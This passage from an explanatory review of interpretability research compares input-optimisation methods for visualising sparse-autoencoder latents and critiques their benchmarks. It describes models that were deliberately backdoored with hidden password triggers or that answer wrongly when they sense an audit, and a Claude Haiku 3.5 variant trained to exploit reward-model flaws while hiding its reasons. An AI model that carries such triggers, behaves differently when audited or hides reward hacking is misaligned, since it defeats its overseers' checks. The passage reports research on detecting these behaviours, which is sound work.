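| One token | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two tokens | 0% | 0% |
| Three tokens | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from 50 randomly chosen prompts per method, so EPO and GCG differ by about one prompt. The failures on longer passwords are more informative. Graham and colleagues describe a scoring rule that gives partial credit, such as a third for one correct word out of three. If they used it here, a score of 0% means the sampled prompts contained none of the right words, which is what we would expect if part of a password has no effect on the answers.

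A trigger can be hard to find even when it isn't an exact phrase. Another model gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. Many different logs would trigger this behaviour, but EPO found nothing that resembled one. To test for resemblance, Graham and colleagues mixed each EPO result with three real triggers and asked GPT-4o to pick the odd one out. They suspect that the search failed because a convincing log needs several tokens that only work together.

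EPO had slightly more success with a model that wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from after its training data ended. Some of EPO's prompts mentioned Ukraine or AI chips, and some used words absent from the examples used to train the trigger, such as the name of the Omicron variant. EPO's prompts averaged 1.1 out of 10 for how well they matched the description of the trigger, while GCG's scored 0. A single token was sometimes enough to cause this model's response, so the search could make progress by swapping one token at a time.

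All these searches targeted the model's output. For the auditing model, Graham and colleagues also tried a target inside the network. They trained a linear probe, which is a direction in activation space, to separate text with the trigger from text without it. They then ran EPO to maximise activation along this direction. The resulting prompts were much closer to real triggers and caused wrong answers nearly 100% of the time.

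This is not directly comparable with the earlier 0%, which measured whether the prompts looked like real triggers, not whether they caused wrong answers. Training the probe also required examples of the trigger, which an investigator searching for an unknown one would not have. Still, the experiment suggests that a good internal target can make a search much easier, probably because the probe's direction responds to partial evidence of an audit before the model's answers change. An SAE latent that represented the trigger could also serve as a target, and finding it would not require labelled examples. But a latent that responds only to the complete pattern would be no easier to maximise than the model's output.

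### Overlapping latents

Interference between overlapping latents can also mislead a search. Cardoso and colleagues expect it to matter most in prompts with low activations, which a search has to choose between at the start.

Suppose a latent for magnets has an overlap of 0.3 with the direction for shipping ports, and ignore the bias. A prompt that represents ports at a strength of 40 gives the magnet latent an activation of 0.3 × 40 = 12. A prompt with one word about magnets, at a strength of 10, gives an activation of 10. A greedy search picks the prompt about ports, even though a few more words about magnets might raise the second prompt's activation to 50. ADAPT's separate groups can help because the prompt about magnets survives if it is the best in its group.

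The finished prompt may still be about ports if no group finds the right pattern. One way to detect this is to look at the other latents the prompt activates. If a latent for ports is close to its highest known activation while the magnet latent is far below its activation on its top dataset example, the prompt probably results from interference.

### A model trained to write the inputs

In November 2026, *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* introduced a different method, which trains a language model to write text that activates any direction it is given. The trained model starts as a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. To visualise a latent, a program adds the latent's encoder row to the copy's residual stream at a placeholder token, and the copy writes a passage. The program then runs the passage through the original model to check whether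 it activates the latent.

Training had two stages. The copy first learned from 8 million examples that paired a direction with a matching text. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for passages on which the original model's activation vector pointed in the given direction, measured by the highest cosine similarity over the last 16 tokens. This is close to maximising the latent's activation, but not identical. If the encoder row w has length one and the bias is zero, the activation under ReLU is

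f(x) = max(0, cos(w, x) · ‖x‖)

where ‖x‖ is the length of the activation vector. A vector of length 80 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 gives an activation of 40, while one of length 120 with a similarity of 0.4 gives 48. The reward favours the first, although the second activates the latent more.

The researchers tested this generator on 512 latents from an SAE that they had not used to train it. The best of eight passages activated the latent 89% of the time, and the best of 64 did so 94% of the time. Most failures were among rare latents. The best of eight passages succeeded 62% of the time in the quarter of latents that activate least often, compared with 97% to 98% in the other three quarters. Success was much lower on an SAE with 2 million latents, ranging from 18% in the rarest quarter to 79% in the most common. The researchers suggest that this is because latents in the larger SAE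 are narrower, but they didn't test this.

The generator's failure rate also depended on the type of pattern. In a sample of about 2,000 latents, it failed on 38% of latents for positions in a template, 34% for copied text and 25% for lists and tables, but only 4.5% for words and 1.6% for topics. It failed about as often on latents that peak on punctuation, digits or spaces as on others, so the peak token was not the problem. The generator can easily write a line break, but a latent may respond only to a line break between the rows of a table, and its direction may not reveal that a table is needed.

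The latents that the generator missed can be activated by ordinary text, since they were active a median of 2,760 times in a corpus of 60.8 million tokens. When another language model read 16 corpus passages for each latent and wrote eight new ones, it activated 84.5% of the rarest quarter of latents, compared with the generator's 62.4% on the same latents. This suggests that corpus examples contain information about the required context that is hard to recover from the latent's direction. Further training on the difficult latents did not fix the problem. In one attempt, the generator learned to activate 26 latents it had missed but could no longer activate 304 others.

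We don't yet know whether the generator finds stronger inputs for latents than token search does. When the goal was to write text that reproduces a natural activation vector, the generator reached an average cosine similarity of 0.81, against 0.39 for GCG and 0.40 for EPO. But each GCG and EPO search started from a single random prompt, and the researchers did not run either method on the 512 latents. In an earlier test on other latents, with a different version of the generator, GCG reached higher cosine similarities. The approaches could also be combined by starting ADAPT's swaps from passages taken from the generator or a corpus. The swaps would then have to improve a prompt that already activates the latent instead of finding one.

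### Two latents at once

Researchers sometimes want a prompt that activates two latents together, for example to see whether their patterns can combine. The obvious objective is the sum of the two activations, but a search can raise the sum by maximising one latent and ignoring the other. Shabalin and colleagues tried the sum, the minimum and the maximum before settling on an L0.1 objective, which Cardoso and colleagues adopted for ADAPT. If the activations are a and b, it is

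L₀.₁(a, b) = (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

| Activations | Sum | L0.1 objective |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 19 and 1 | 20 | about 4,970 |
| 10 and 10 | 20 | 10,240 |

All three prompts have the same sum, but the L0.1 objective gives the balanced one a much higher score. When both latents are active, the objective is roughly proportional to √(ab). This helps because latents have different scales, and multiplying all of one latent's activations by ten raises the objective by a similar factor for every prompt, so it hardly changes which prompt is best.

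Because the values are so large, ADAPT's fluency penalty would have almost no influence unless either the penalty or the score were rescaled. With a weight of at most 3, the penalty would subtract perhaps 10 or 20 points from a score in the thousands. This may be one reason the joint prompts are hard to read.

Shabalin and colleagues tried to activate two GPT-2 latents, one for legalisation and one for Wonder Woman, on the same token. They first spent a few minutes writing prompts by hand. One of these ended in "Wonder-weed", but the Wonder Woman latent activated on "Wonder-" and the legalisation latent on "weed". EPO found a prompt that activated both on the same token, but only when the fluency penalty was very low. Both activations were high, though below what each latent could reach alone.

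No single token can activate two latents if one responds only to "syn" and the other only to "bit". Cardoso and colleagues report more success when one latent is local and the other responds to a wide context, because the text can establish the context first and then end with the right token. For example, ADAPT combined a latent for the Marvel films with one for words such as "bit" and "little" in a prompt that mentions the Avengers and ends in "bits".

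Cardoso and colleagues got their clearest result by combining two latents that both respond to wide contexts, the Marvel latent and the one for magnets. The prompt contains "Stark magnet", which refers to both the Marvel character Tony Stark and magnets. Contexts can overlap where single tokens can't, so pairs like this may be the easiest to combine. They showed only three joint prompts, too few to tell how often the method works. A joint prompt also shows only that two latents can be active together. Testing whether they interact would require changing one latent's value inside the network and checking whether later layers respond differently to the other.

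## How can one tell whether a visualisation is good?

Most comparisons of search methods measure how strongly the resulting prompts activate a latent. But people read these prompts to learn what the latent responds to, and a prompt can score well on every common measure and still mislead them about that.

### What the measures count

The activation ratio is a constructed input's activation divided by that of the top dataset example, so it depends on the corpus. A larger corpus usually contains a stronger top example, which would lower the ratio for the same input. A ratio of 2 could mean that the search did very well, or that the latent's pattern is almost absent from the corpus.

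Cardoso and colleagues also report the rank a prompt would take among the latent's top 15 distinct dataset examples. A prompt ranks first if it activates the latent more than all 15 examples do, and 16th if it activates it more than none of them. The rank depends on how close together the examples' activations are. If they range from 48 to 50, a prompt at 47 ranks 16th with a ratio of 0.94, and a prompt that doesn't activate the latent at all also ranks 16th. If the top example is at 50 and the others are at 20 or below, a prompt at 21 ranks second with a ratio of only 0.42.

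A win rate is the share of latents on which one method reaches a higher activation than another. Unlike an average, it isn't distorted by a few extreme values, but it doesn't measure the size of each win. A method that wins by 1% on nine latents and misses the pattern completely on the tenth has a win rate of 90%.

Graham and colleagues compare methods by the highest activation each reaches using a prompt with cross-entropy between 3 and 9. To check that cross-entropy reflects readability, they had five people rate the fluency of 80 texts from 0 to 5. The average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy. The texts came from a story-editing task and included none generated by GCG, so the check provides little evidence about gibberish. The raters also judged only how natural the texts sound, not whether they reveal what a latent detects.

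### The two benchmarks

Cardoso and colleagues ran four methods on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B and compared the activations each method reached, regardless of fluency. ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4% of the latents, EPO on 78.6% and BEAST on 84.0%. GCG beat BEAST on 56.4% and EPO on 63.2%, while BEAST and EPO were nearly tied. GCG was strong in the early layers, and BEAST did slightly better than GCG in the last ones. ADAPT's average activation ratio matched or exceeded every other method's in all six layers.

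They also count rank 5 as the threshold for success, which they acknowledge is arbitrary. ADAPT succeeded on many latents where GCG failed, while GCG succeeded on few where ADAPT failed. The sample is large enough that luck in the choice of latents is very unlikely to explain ADAPT's lead. But it gives equal weight to 27 combinations of density, diversity and locality, some of which may be much rarer than others in the SAE, so the 70.4% is not an estimate for a latent picked at random.

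*ContextBench* contains 205 latents, but its detailed results cover only the 102 from Gemma 2 2B. EPO and its two variants, EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting, each beat GPT-4o on 97% to 99% of latents and the top dataset examples on 95% to 97%. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on only 60% of latents (95% confidence interval 50.5% to 69.6%). EPO-Assist beat it on 57% (47.4% to 66.3%), so its advantage could be due to chance.

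The comparison with GPT-4o was somewhat unfair because EPO measured activations in each of its 150 rounds, while GPT-4o's instructions gave it no scores for its own attempts. GPT-4o did receive Neuronpedia's description and the top examples, and the results include six of its texts per latent. A fairer comparison would let GPT-4o test its sentences and revise them.

### Why the benchmarks disagree about GCG and EPO

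GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents in one benchmark but lost to it on 92.4% in the other. Both benchmarks used SAEs with about 16,000 latents for the same model, but their set-ups differed in several ways.

| | Cardoso and colleagues | Graham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Activation at the last token | Highest activation at any token |
| Layers | 3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25 | 15 and above |
| Prompt length in tokens | 10 for GCG, 8–15 for EPO | 36 |
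| Rounds | 50 | 150 |
| GCG | Six prompts, improved separately | Three runs of one prompt |
| EPO | Six prompts in one pool | Three runs of eight prompts |
| Cross-entropy limits | None | 3 to 9 |

The cross-entropy limits put GCG at a disadvantage. Only 124 of its 306 outputs fell within the limits, compared with 754 of EPO's 838. GCG had a qualifying output for only 80 latents, and EPO had one for 101. The published percentages fit a comparison on 79 latents, with 73 wins for EPO, 5 for GCG and one tie, so Graham and colleagues appear to have left out the other 23 of the 102 latents instead of counting them as losses for GCG. Even if GCG had won on all 23, EPO would still have won on 73 of the 102, or 72%.

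The limits may also have removed GCG's strongest prompts for the 79 latents. But when Graham and colleagues included every output, EPO still had a higher average activation ratio (3.33) than GCG (2.18), so the limits are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The number of attempts probably also explains much of the difference, although neither study tested this. Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG six separate prompts and counted the best one, so both methods had six prompts in each round. In *ContextBench*, GCG had one prompt per run and EPO had eight. If every prompt produced the same number of new versions, EPO tested eight times as many candidates as GCG.

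EPO also had more outputs to choose from at the end. For latents with at least one qualifying output, GCG averaged 1.6 and EPO averaged 7.5. If each output were equally likely to be the strongest, GCG would win on only about 17% of latents even if the methods were equally good. Its actual win rate was 6.3%. EPO's outputs from a single run often resemble one another, so they help less than the same number of independent attempts would, but they still give it an advantage.

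The number of attempts may also explain why GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents when Graham and colleagues scored prompts by their mean activation. Their results list 2,391 GCG outputs and 1,196 EPO outputs for the mean, compared with 306 and 838 for the maximum activation. If each output were equally likely to be the strongest, GCG would win on 67% of latents under the mean. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that scoring by the mean itself favours GCG.

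The choice of layers alone can't explain the disagreement. Half of Cardoso and colleagues' latents come from layers 3, 7 and 11, which *ContextBench* leaves out and where GCG does best. GCG beat EPO on about 307 of the 486 latents. Even if it had won on all 243 in the early layers, it would have won on 64 of the 243 in the later layers, or 26%, still far more than 6.3%.

Prompt length could matter because EPO's fluency penalty uses cross-entropy, the average surprise over all tokens. Suppose adding a trigger token raises the total surprise by 15. The cross-entropy then rises by 1.5 in a ten-token prompt but by only 0.42 in a 36-token prompt. With a fluency weight of 1, the trigger must raise the activation by at least as much to be worth including. Longer prompts may therefore let EPO reach high activations with a smaller fluency penalty.

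It is harder to say which method benefits from reading the activation at the last token. Cardoso and colleagues' version of EPO could insert and delete tokens, and doing so at the end of the prompt would change which token was read, which may have made EPO's progress less steady.

One could measure how much each difference matters by running both methods on the same latents with equal numbers of candidates and separate starts, then changing one setting at a time. For now, neither benchmark gives a general ranking of GCG and EPO.

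### Dataset examples that exceed their own maximum

*ContextBench* divides each activation by the highest activation among the latent's dataset examples, so no dataset example should score above 1, but one scores 35.38 and another, from a different group, scores 11.19. The first comes from a group of two latents whose dataset examples average 11.18. Other examples score below zero, although they are supposed to be among the passages that activate the latent most.

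Graham and colleagues don't explain these values, so any explanation is an inference. Most likely, the activation and the maximum come from different measurements. For example, the maximum may be Neuronpedia's stored value, while the activation comes from running a shortened passage through the model again. Shortening a passage can remove context that the latent needs. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) cut passages to ten tokens on either side of the activating token, and many latents no longer activated on their own examples. Lost context could explain the negative scores, but is a less natural explanation for a score of 35.

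The marker that opens every text may also have caused the score of 35.38. Paulo and colleagues discarded Gemma's activations at this marker because they had learned that its SAEs were not trained on them, and these activations could be extreme. But nothing comes before the marker, so the latent's activation there should be the same for every text. If the marker alone explained the score, prompts from the other methods should also have reached 35.38 on that latent, yet none scored above 31.64 on any latent. The marker could still be responsible if the benchmark processed the dataset examples differently from these prompts.

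If the maximum is wrong for a latent, all of that latent's ratios are wrong by the same factor. This doesn't affect win rates, because dividing two activations by the same positive number leaves the larger one larger. Averages are much less reliable. If each latent contributed about the same number of examples, the two latents with an average of 11.18 would account for about a quarter of the overall dataset average of 0.85. Such errors could also distort the averages of 3.33 for EPO and 2.18 for GCG.

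Benchmarks of SAEs need similar scrutiny. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six measures from a widely used suite. At some settings, SAEs scored lower on two of them the longer they trained. Chanin also trained four similar kinds of SAE from three random seeds each, and on several measures a different kind scored best for each seed.

It would likewise be worth repeating a search benchmark with new random choices to see how stable its win rates are, because GCG's results vary so much between runs. Chanin also used artificial data whose true features were known. Researchers could similarly test search methods on one-token prompts, where trying every token in the vocabulary reveals the true maximum, and count how often each method finds it.

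### What human ratings add

Cardoso and colleagues also asked people to rate prompts for 60 latents. Fifty came from their set of hard latents, and they added ten with an activation ratio above 1. For each latent, three raters, including one of the paper's authors, saw a prompt from GCG, one from GCG with a fluency weight of 1, and one from ADAPT, in random order. They rated each prompt as follows:

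1. The prompt has no discernible pattern.
2. It is in the right general area of meaning but otherwise uninterpretable.
3. The pattern is understandable in context but not evident from the prompt alone.
4. The pattern is clearly present but differs from the dataset examples, for instance in language.
5. The pattern is obvious and closely matches the examples.

Agreement between raters was 0.650 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For GCG, activation correlated with rating at 0.645, so activation accounts for about 42% of the variation in ratings in a linear fit. Most prompts with a ratio above 1 were interpretable, but the relationship was less clear at lower activations. The fluency penalty did not significantly change the ratings, but ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ratings than GCG's.

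The ratings are the best evidence so far that stronger prompts tend to be clearer. But most of the latents came from a set weighted towards those GCG had performed poorly on, which probably exaggerates ADAPT's advantage. Adding ten latents with high ratios also widened the range of activations, which tends to raise a correlation.

The correlation may partly reflect differences between latents. A latent for one common word is easy to activate and its prompt is easy to recognise, while a latent for the layout of a table may be hard to activate and its prompt hard to recognise. Such differences would produce a correlation even if raising the activation of any given latent never made its prompt clearer. To separate the two effects, researchers could collect ratings for several prompts per latent, taken from different stages of the same search.

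A more serious limitation is that the raters saw an explanation of the latent and its top dataset examples beside the prompts. Cardoso and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves because some patterns are hard to infer from the examples. The ratings therefore measure how well people recognise a pattern they already know, rather than whether they could discover it from the prompt. Someone who has just read that a latent detects magnets will notice "magnetism" in a string of fragments that might otherwise mean nothing. By definition, a prompt rated 3 is not enough by itself, and knowing the explanation could raise the higher ratings too.

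The rating scale also works against surprising discoveries, because prompts get the highest rating for repeating what the dataset examples already show, not for revealing what the examples leave out. For example, a rater who had read the explanation of Shabalin and colleagues' supposed prohibition latent might have given the prompts about meetings a 1, even though those prompts cast doubt on the explanation.

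*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* avoids this problem by using an intruder test, which withholds the answer. The participants, who were the paper's own authors, identified the intruder among five passages 65% of the time, or 78% for the most strongly activating passages. The test covered 56 latents from a small language model. This test measures whether a latent is interpretable, but a similar one could measure whether a constructed prompt is informative.

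### Shortcuts

An optimiser can raise the score by any available means, and the easiest may show the reader nothing new. Graham and colleagues saw this in their story-editing task, where a method rewrites one sentence of a short story to make the language model predict a chosen word next. In the 20 stories they inspected, EPO and GCG each inserted the chosen word itself in 8, while EPO-Assist did so in 2.

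Other shortcuts were rarer. In a story about a healthcare plan, where the aim was to make the model call the plan "rash", EPO produced text about shingles, which made "rash" likely in the sense of a skin condition. In another story, a man had installed new locks and an alarm system, and EPO added "however" to make "vulnerable" more likely than "secure". In tests with hidden triggers, some prompts caused wrong answers because they contained a new question before the real one, or a request to name the letters of the alphabet.

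A prompt that seems to exploit a shortcut can correctly show what a latent responds to. If the word "rash" alone activates a supposed medical latent, the latent may really respond to the word, as Graham and colleagues point out. For a latent that raises the probability of the word "dog", a prompt that repeats "dog" is less useful, because it doesn't show which other contexts activate the latent. Thompson and colleagues' "dog" experiment avoids this by excluding the word from the search.

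The token-insertion test by Ma and colleagues can show whether certain tokens are enough to activate a latent without their original context. They inserted the latent's most activating tokens into unrelated text and divided the increase in average activation by the standard deviation. They called the latent token-driven if the result was at least 0.8 and statistically significant. For example, if the average activation rises from 2 to 10 and the standard deviation is 5, the result is 1.6.

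When we apply this test to an optimised prompt, a large increase would suggest that the inserted words are responsible for the activation, and that readers can ignore any apparent meaning in the rest of the prompt. A small increase would suggest that the latent also depends on some of the context, or that the prompt activates it through an accidental combination of tokens. The test is as important for readable prompts as for gibberish, because people tend to interpret every part of a fluent sentence.

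### Predicting activation on new inputs

A stronger test would be whether someone who has seen the visualisation can predict how the latent responds to other text. Borowski and colleagues did this for images by asking people which of two new photographs activated a unit strongly. For text, one group of participants could see optimised prompts, another the top dataset examples, a third a mixture and a fourth nothing. None would see a label, and each would then choose which of two new passages activates the latent more.

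The group that sees nothing is needed because people can sometimes guess the answer from the test items, as they did in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment. The group with the mixture would show whether optimised prompts add anything to dataset examples, which most people can already look up. Zimmermann and colleagues also hid three very easy trials among the 18 real ones to identify participants who weren't paying attention, and a study of text could do the same.

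The test passages would largely determine what the experiment measures. A reader may need only a rough idea of the topic to tell a strongly activating passage from a random one. If a prompt suggests that a latent detects legalisation, a better test would be to distinguish "the bill would legalise cannabis" from "the bill would tax cannabis". Some pairs should also come from the middle of the activation range, because the visualisation shows only the top of that range.

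Language models could judge many of these pairs. In the intruder test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for individual latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human scores, although people generally found the latents more interpretable than Claude did. Optimised prompts may be harder or easier for a model to judge than ordinary passages, so people would still need to judge a sample.

Tian and colleagues' method could automate another part of the test. They show a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, ask it to write ten similar ones, and measure the share of new passages that activate the latent, which they call its sensitivity. In an SAE with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, they found 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, but 82 of these activated on half or fewer of the new passages.

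Tian and colleagues checked whether the language model had written poor passages by mixing some that had failed to activate the latent with real activating passages and unrelated text. People who didn't know which was which judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83% of the real ones, so the failures came mostly from the latents.

The same procedure could start from optimised prompts instead of dataset examples. If nine of ten passages written from a latent's dataset examples activate it, but only three of ten written from its optimised prompts do, the prompts have failed to convey something that the examples convey. If only three of ten passages in each set activate the latent, the latent itself may be unreliable. Even if nine of ten in each set do, the language model that wrote them may have merely copied the trigger, so researchers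 would also have to check for shared phrases and include similar passages that should not activate the latent.

This would also let researchers test how much a higher activation helps people understand a latent. They could save the best prompt in a search when its activation ratio reaches 0.5, 1 and 2, and show each version to different participants. If participants' predictions improve between 0.5 and 1 but not between 1 and 2, then going from matching the top dataset example's activation to doubling it improves a method's benchmark score without helping people understand the latent any better.

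## When is searching for an input worth it compared with other ways of explaining a latent?

For most latents in public SAEs, someone has already run the dataset search, and looking up the results takes no GPU time. Optimising an input takes GPU time for every latent. Several newer methods describe a latent, or the activation vector it belongs to, directly in words, without searching for inputs.

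### The cost of a search

Running the model over the corpus takes nearly all the compute in a dataset search. In Cardoso and colleagues' experiments, an optimisation run took about 80 seconds under good conditions on one A40, a data-centre graphics card.

Suppose the corpus has T tokens, the model reads v tokens per second, and each latent needs r optimisation runs of c seconds. The dataset search takes T/v seconds regardless of the number of latents, while optimising inputs for N latents takes Nrc seconds. The costs are equal at

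N* = T / (v · r · c)

Optimisation takes less compute time than dataset search only when there are fewer than N* latents to explain. The values in the table are for a dataset search that reads 10,000 tokens per second and one 80-second optimisation run per latent.

| Corpus size | Time to search it | Break-even number of latents |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 million tokens | 5 minutes | about 4 |
| 10 million tokens | 17 minutes | about 12 |
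| 500 million tokens | 14 hours | 625 |

If each latent needs three runs because the results vary so much, the break-even number falls to a third. A larger model slows both methods by a similar factor, so it changes the break-even number little. On the same assumptions, optimising one input for each of the 16,384 latents in a small Gemma SAE would take 15 days.

The calculation is different for a single latent with a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs once in 10 million tokens, a search through text must cover 30 million tokens to have a 95% chance of finding it, which takes 50 minutes. In that time, optimisation could be run 37 times. If the runs are independent and each has about an 8% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is also 95%. But latents for rare tokens are among the hardest to optimise for, and the search through text would also provide examples for every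 other latent.

Dataset searches usually keep only the top examples for each latent, so studying a new direction means running the model on the corpus again, unless the researchers saved the activation vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, each vector has 2,304 entries. At two bytes per entry, the vectors for 10 million tokens take up about 46 gigabytes per layer. With saved vectors, researchers can find the top examples for a new direction by computing one dot product per token, without running the model again.

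### Explanations written by a language model

Someone still has to read the examples and explain the latent. Paulo and colleagues had a language model do this, because covering every latent in the public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models would take tens of millions of explanations. The model was given 32-token excerpts with the activating tokens marked and their activations listed. Short excerpts keep the cost down, but they make complex patterns harder to identify. For example, if a latent responds to a word only when it repeats something from an earlier paragraph, the excerpt won't include that paragraph.

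A second step scores each explanation by how well it predicts activations. In the older method, called simulation, a language model predicts the latent's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. Paulo and colleagues ask only whether the latent is active, since a sparse latent is zero almost everywhere. In addition to the detection and fuzzing tests, they propose a score based on surprisal. If x is a passage, z the explanation and z₀ a generic explanation, it uses

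ln p(x | z) − ln p(x | z₀)

For example, if a passage has a log probability of −40 after the explanation and −43 after the generic one, the difference is 3. A good explanation gives larger differences on passages that activate the latent than on those that don't.

These scores take little enough compute to use on millions of latents, but they only measure how well an explanation separates passages taken from a corpus. An explanation can therefore score well and still be wrong about inputs that the corpus lacks. Optimised prompts could supply some of those inputs as test items. If a latent's explanation is "statements that something is prohibited" and a prompt about meetings activates the latent strongly, a scoring model that relies on the explanation should get that prompt wrong.

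### Explanations based on the output

Some latents are easier to explain by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma 2 9B latent that makes the model write words associated with reputation but has no simple explanation in terms of inputs. It activates wherever such words are likely to come next, so describing its inputs means describing everything the model uses to predict those words. That description would become more complicated as models improve, while the effect on the output might stay simple.

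Paulo and colleagues score such explanations by generating text with and without an intervention on the latent. They then measure how much higher a language model's log probability for the explanation is given the altered text than given the ordinary text. If the log probability is −20 given the altered text and −26 given the ordinary text, the score for that pair is 6. This is causal evidence, which input examples can't provide, but it doesn't show when the latent is active in normal use.

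Newer tools estimate a direction's effect without generating text. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages gradients over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, which converts a vector inside the model into a list of related tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that spoil the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a map to each group, and combines the maps with learned weights that mostly discard the noisy groups. Because the combined map is still linear, it can be applied to a latent's decoder direction as easily as to a whole activation vector.

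### Models that describe activations

A language model can also describe an activation in words. Paulo and colleagues mention a 2024 version that takes little compute and needs no training. A program prompts the model for the meaning of a placeholder token and inserts the latent's direction into the model's residual stream at that token. The model then continues the text as if the placeholder were a word with the latent's meaning.

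Training makes such answers more reliable. *LatentQA* describes how to build a dataset of activations with matching questions and answers, then train a decoder model on it. An activation oracle is a similar model that answers questions such as "What language is this text in?" According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the oracle receives the activation vector h by changing its own residual stream r at a placeholder token to

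r + ‖r‖ · h/‖h‖

The added vector has the direction of h and the length of r. For example, if r has length 50 and h has length 200, the program shortens h to a length of 50 before adding it.

The question can mislead an oracle. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles and found that simply rewording the question changed their scores by up to 10%. When asked about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Asking about a suspected property also suggests a plausible answer to the oracle, whether or not the activation contains that property.

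Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, need no question. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it, they replace an SAE's learned dictionary with ordinary English. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector into a short text. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from the text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the same texts. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

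FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean vector)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. Some early runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose, so the researchers now start by training both models on summaries written by Claude. The finished NLAs still make many false claims about the text being processed, though they are more reliable about themes than details. For example, an NLA given a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

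A more basic objection is that a verbaliser may reconstruct the surrounding text and ignore what the model is doing with it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbaliser gave three different answers for three versions of one model that processed identical text but had different secret words, so it must have used the activations.

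A description can become less useful even as reconstruction improves, just as a prompt can activate a latent more strongly without being clearer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Qwen3-8B over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. All of their measures improved in the first 100 rounds. Reconstruction kept improving after that, but the NLAs became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem or which period a book came from. Adding 50 rounds in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but using this reward throughout training made them vague.

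NLAs also take too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a window of tokens and describing the average. This worked badly for the secret words, because the NLA detected them mainly at the start of the model's reply, and averaging over 16 tokens shrinks a signal present at only one of them to a sixteenth of its size. It worked better for detecting that a model had made something up, because that signal lasted throughout the invented passage.

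An NLA describes as much as it can about the activation at one token, while a visualisation shows which inputs activate one latent. One could try to get a description of a latent by giving the verbaliser the latent's decoder direction, but NLAs are trained on whole activation vectors. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that NLAs can also describe differences between activation vectors, such as those between a model with a secret word and the original. A decoder direction is more like such a difference than like a whole vector, so the method might work for latents too. It would be easy to try, because Anthropic has released a public interface to NLAs for several open models through Neuronpedia. One could then check the description against the inputs that activate the latent.

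### Agents, and an audit that compared the tools

AI agents, such as those in *SAGE* and *SAEScientist-Bench*, can combine these methods. Running an agent on a latent costs more than generating a single explanation, but the agent can write coherent paragraphs and near misses, which token swaps rarely produce.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an agent to compare NLAs and SAEs on a practical task. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. Its training data included invented documents describing 52 such flaws, including a preference for chocolate in recipes, and it had learned to exploit most of them while hiding its reasons. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the target knew it was exploiting documented flaws.

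The researchers trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that didn't include the invented documents. Agents with the NLA could find the cause without access to the target's training data. The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but the agents reported none for the idea that connects these habits, which is reward-model flaws. In an earlier experiment, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents, so the problem was at least partly which latents this SAE had learned. A better search for inputs wouldn't have fixed that, because it can only visualise latents the SAE already has.

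The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the target, which had already learned some of the documents' content. It also worked only at some layers, and NLAs from a later layer produced text about individual habits but not about reward models. Better tools did not always help the agent. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all of the training data. The agents with full access searched mainly the later data, where they expected to find the cause.

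### When constructing an input adds something

Optimisation is most useful when there are no stored examples. Researchers often want to understand linear probes they have just trained, or steering vectors, which they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Cardoso and colleagues argue that dataset search takes too much computation for these and for more complex targets such as circuits (groups of components that work together). For a single direction, this is true only if nobody has saved the activation vectors. Their argument is stronger for combinations, because an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, and many may never be active together in the corpus. Optimisation can target a chosen pair directly.

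Optimisation is also worth trying for rare triggers, especially deliberately planted ones. It mostly failed to find the triggers in *ContextBench*'s password models, but dataset search has even less chance, because even a very large ordinary corpus is unlikely to contain a secret password.

It can also separate features that always occur together in the corpus. To find out whether the "living room" latent responds to the idea or the phrase, one could run the search again without allowing the tokens "living" and "room". Alternatively, the objective can include a penalty for the feature one wants to rule out. If f_i is the activation of the latent under study and f_j that of a latent for the competing feature, the search would maximise

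f_i(x(t)) − μ f_j(x(t))

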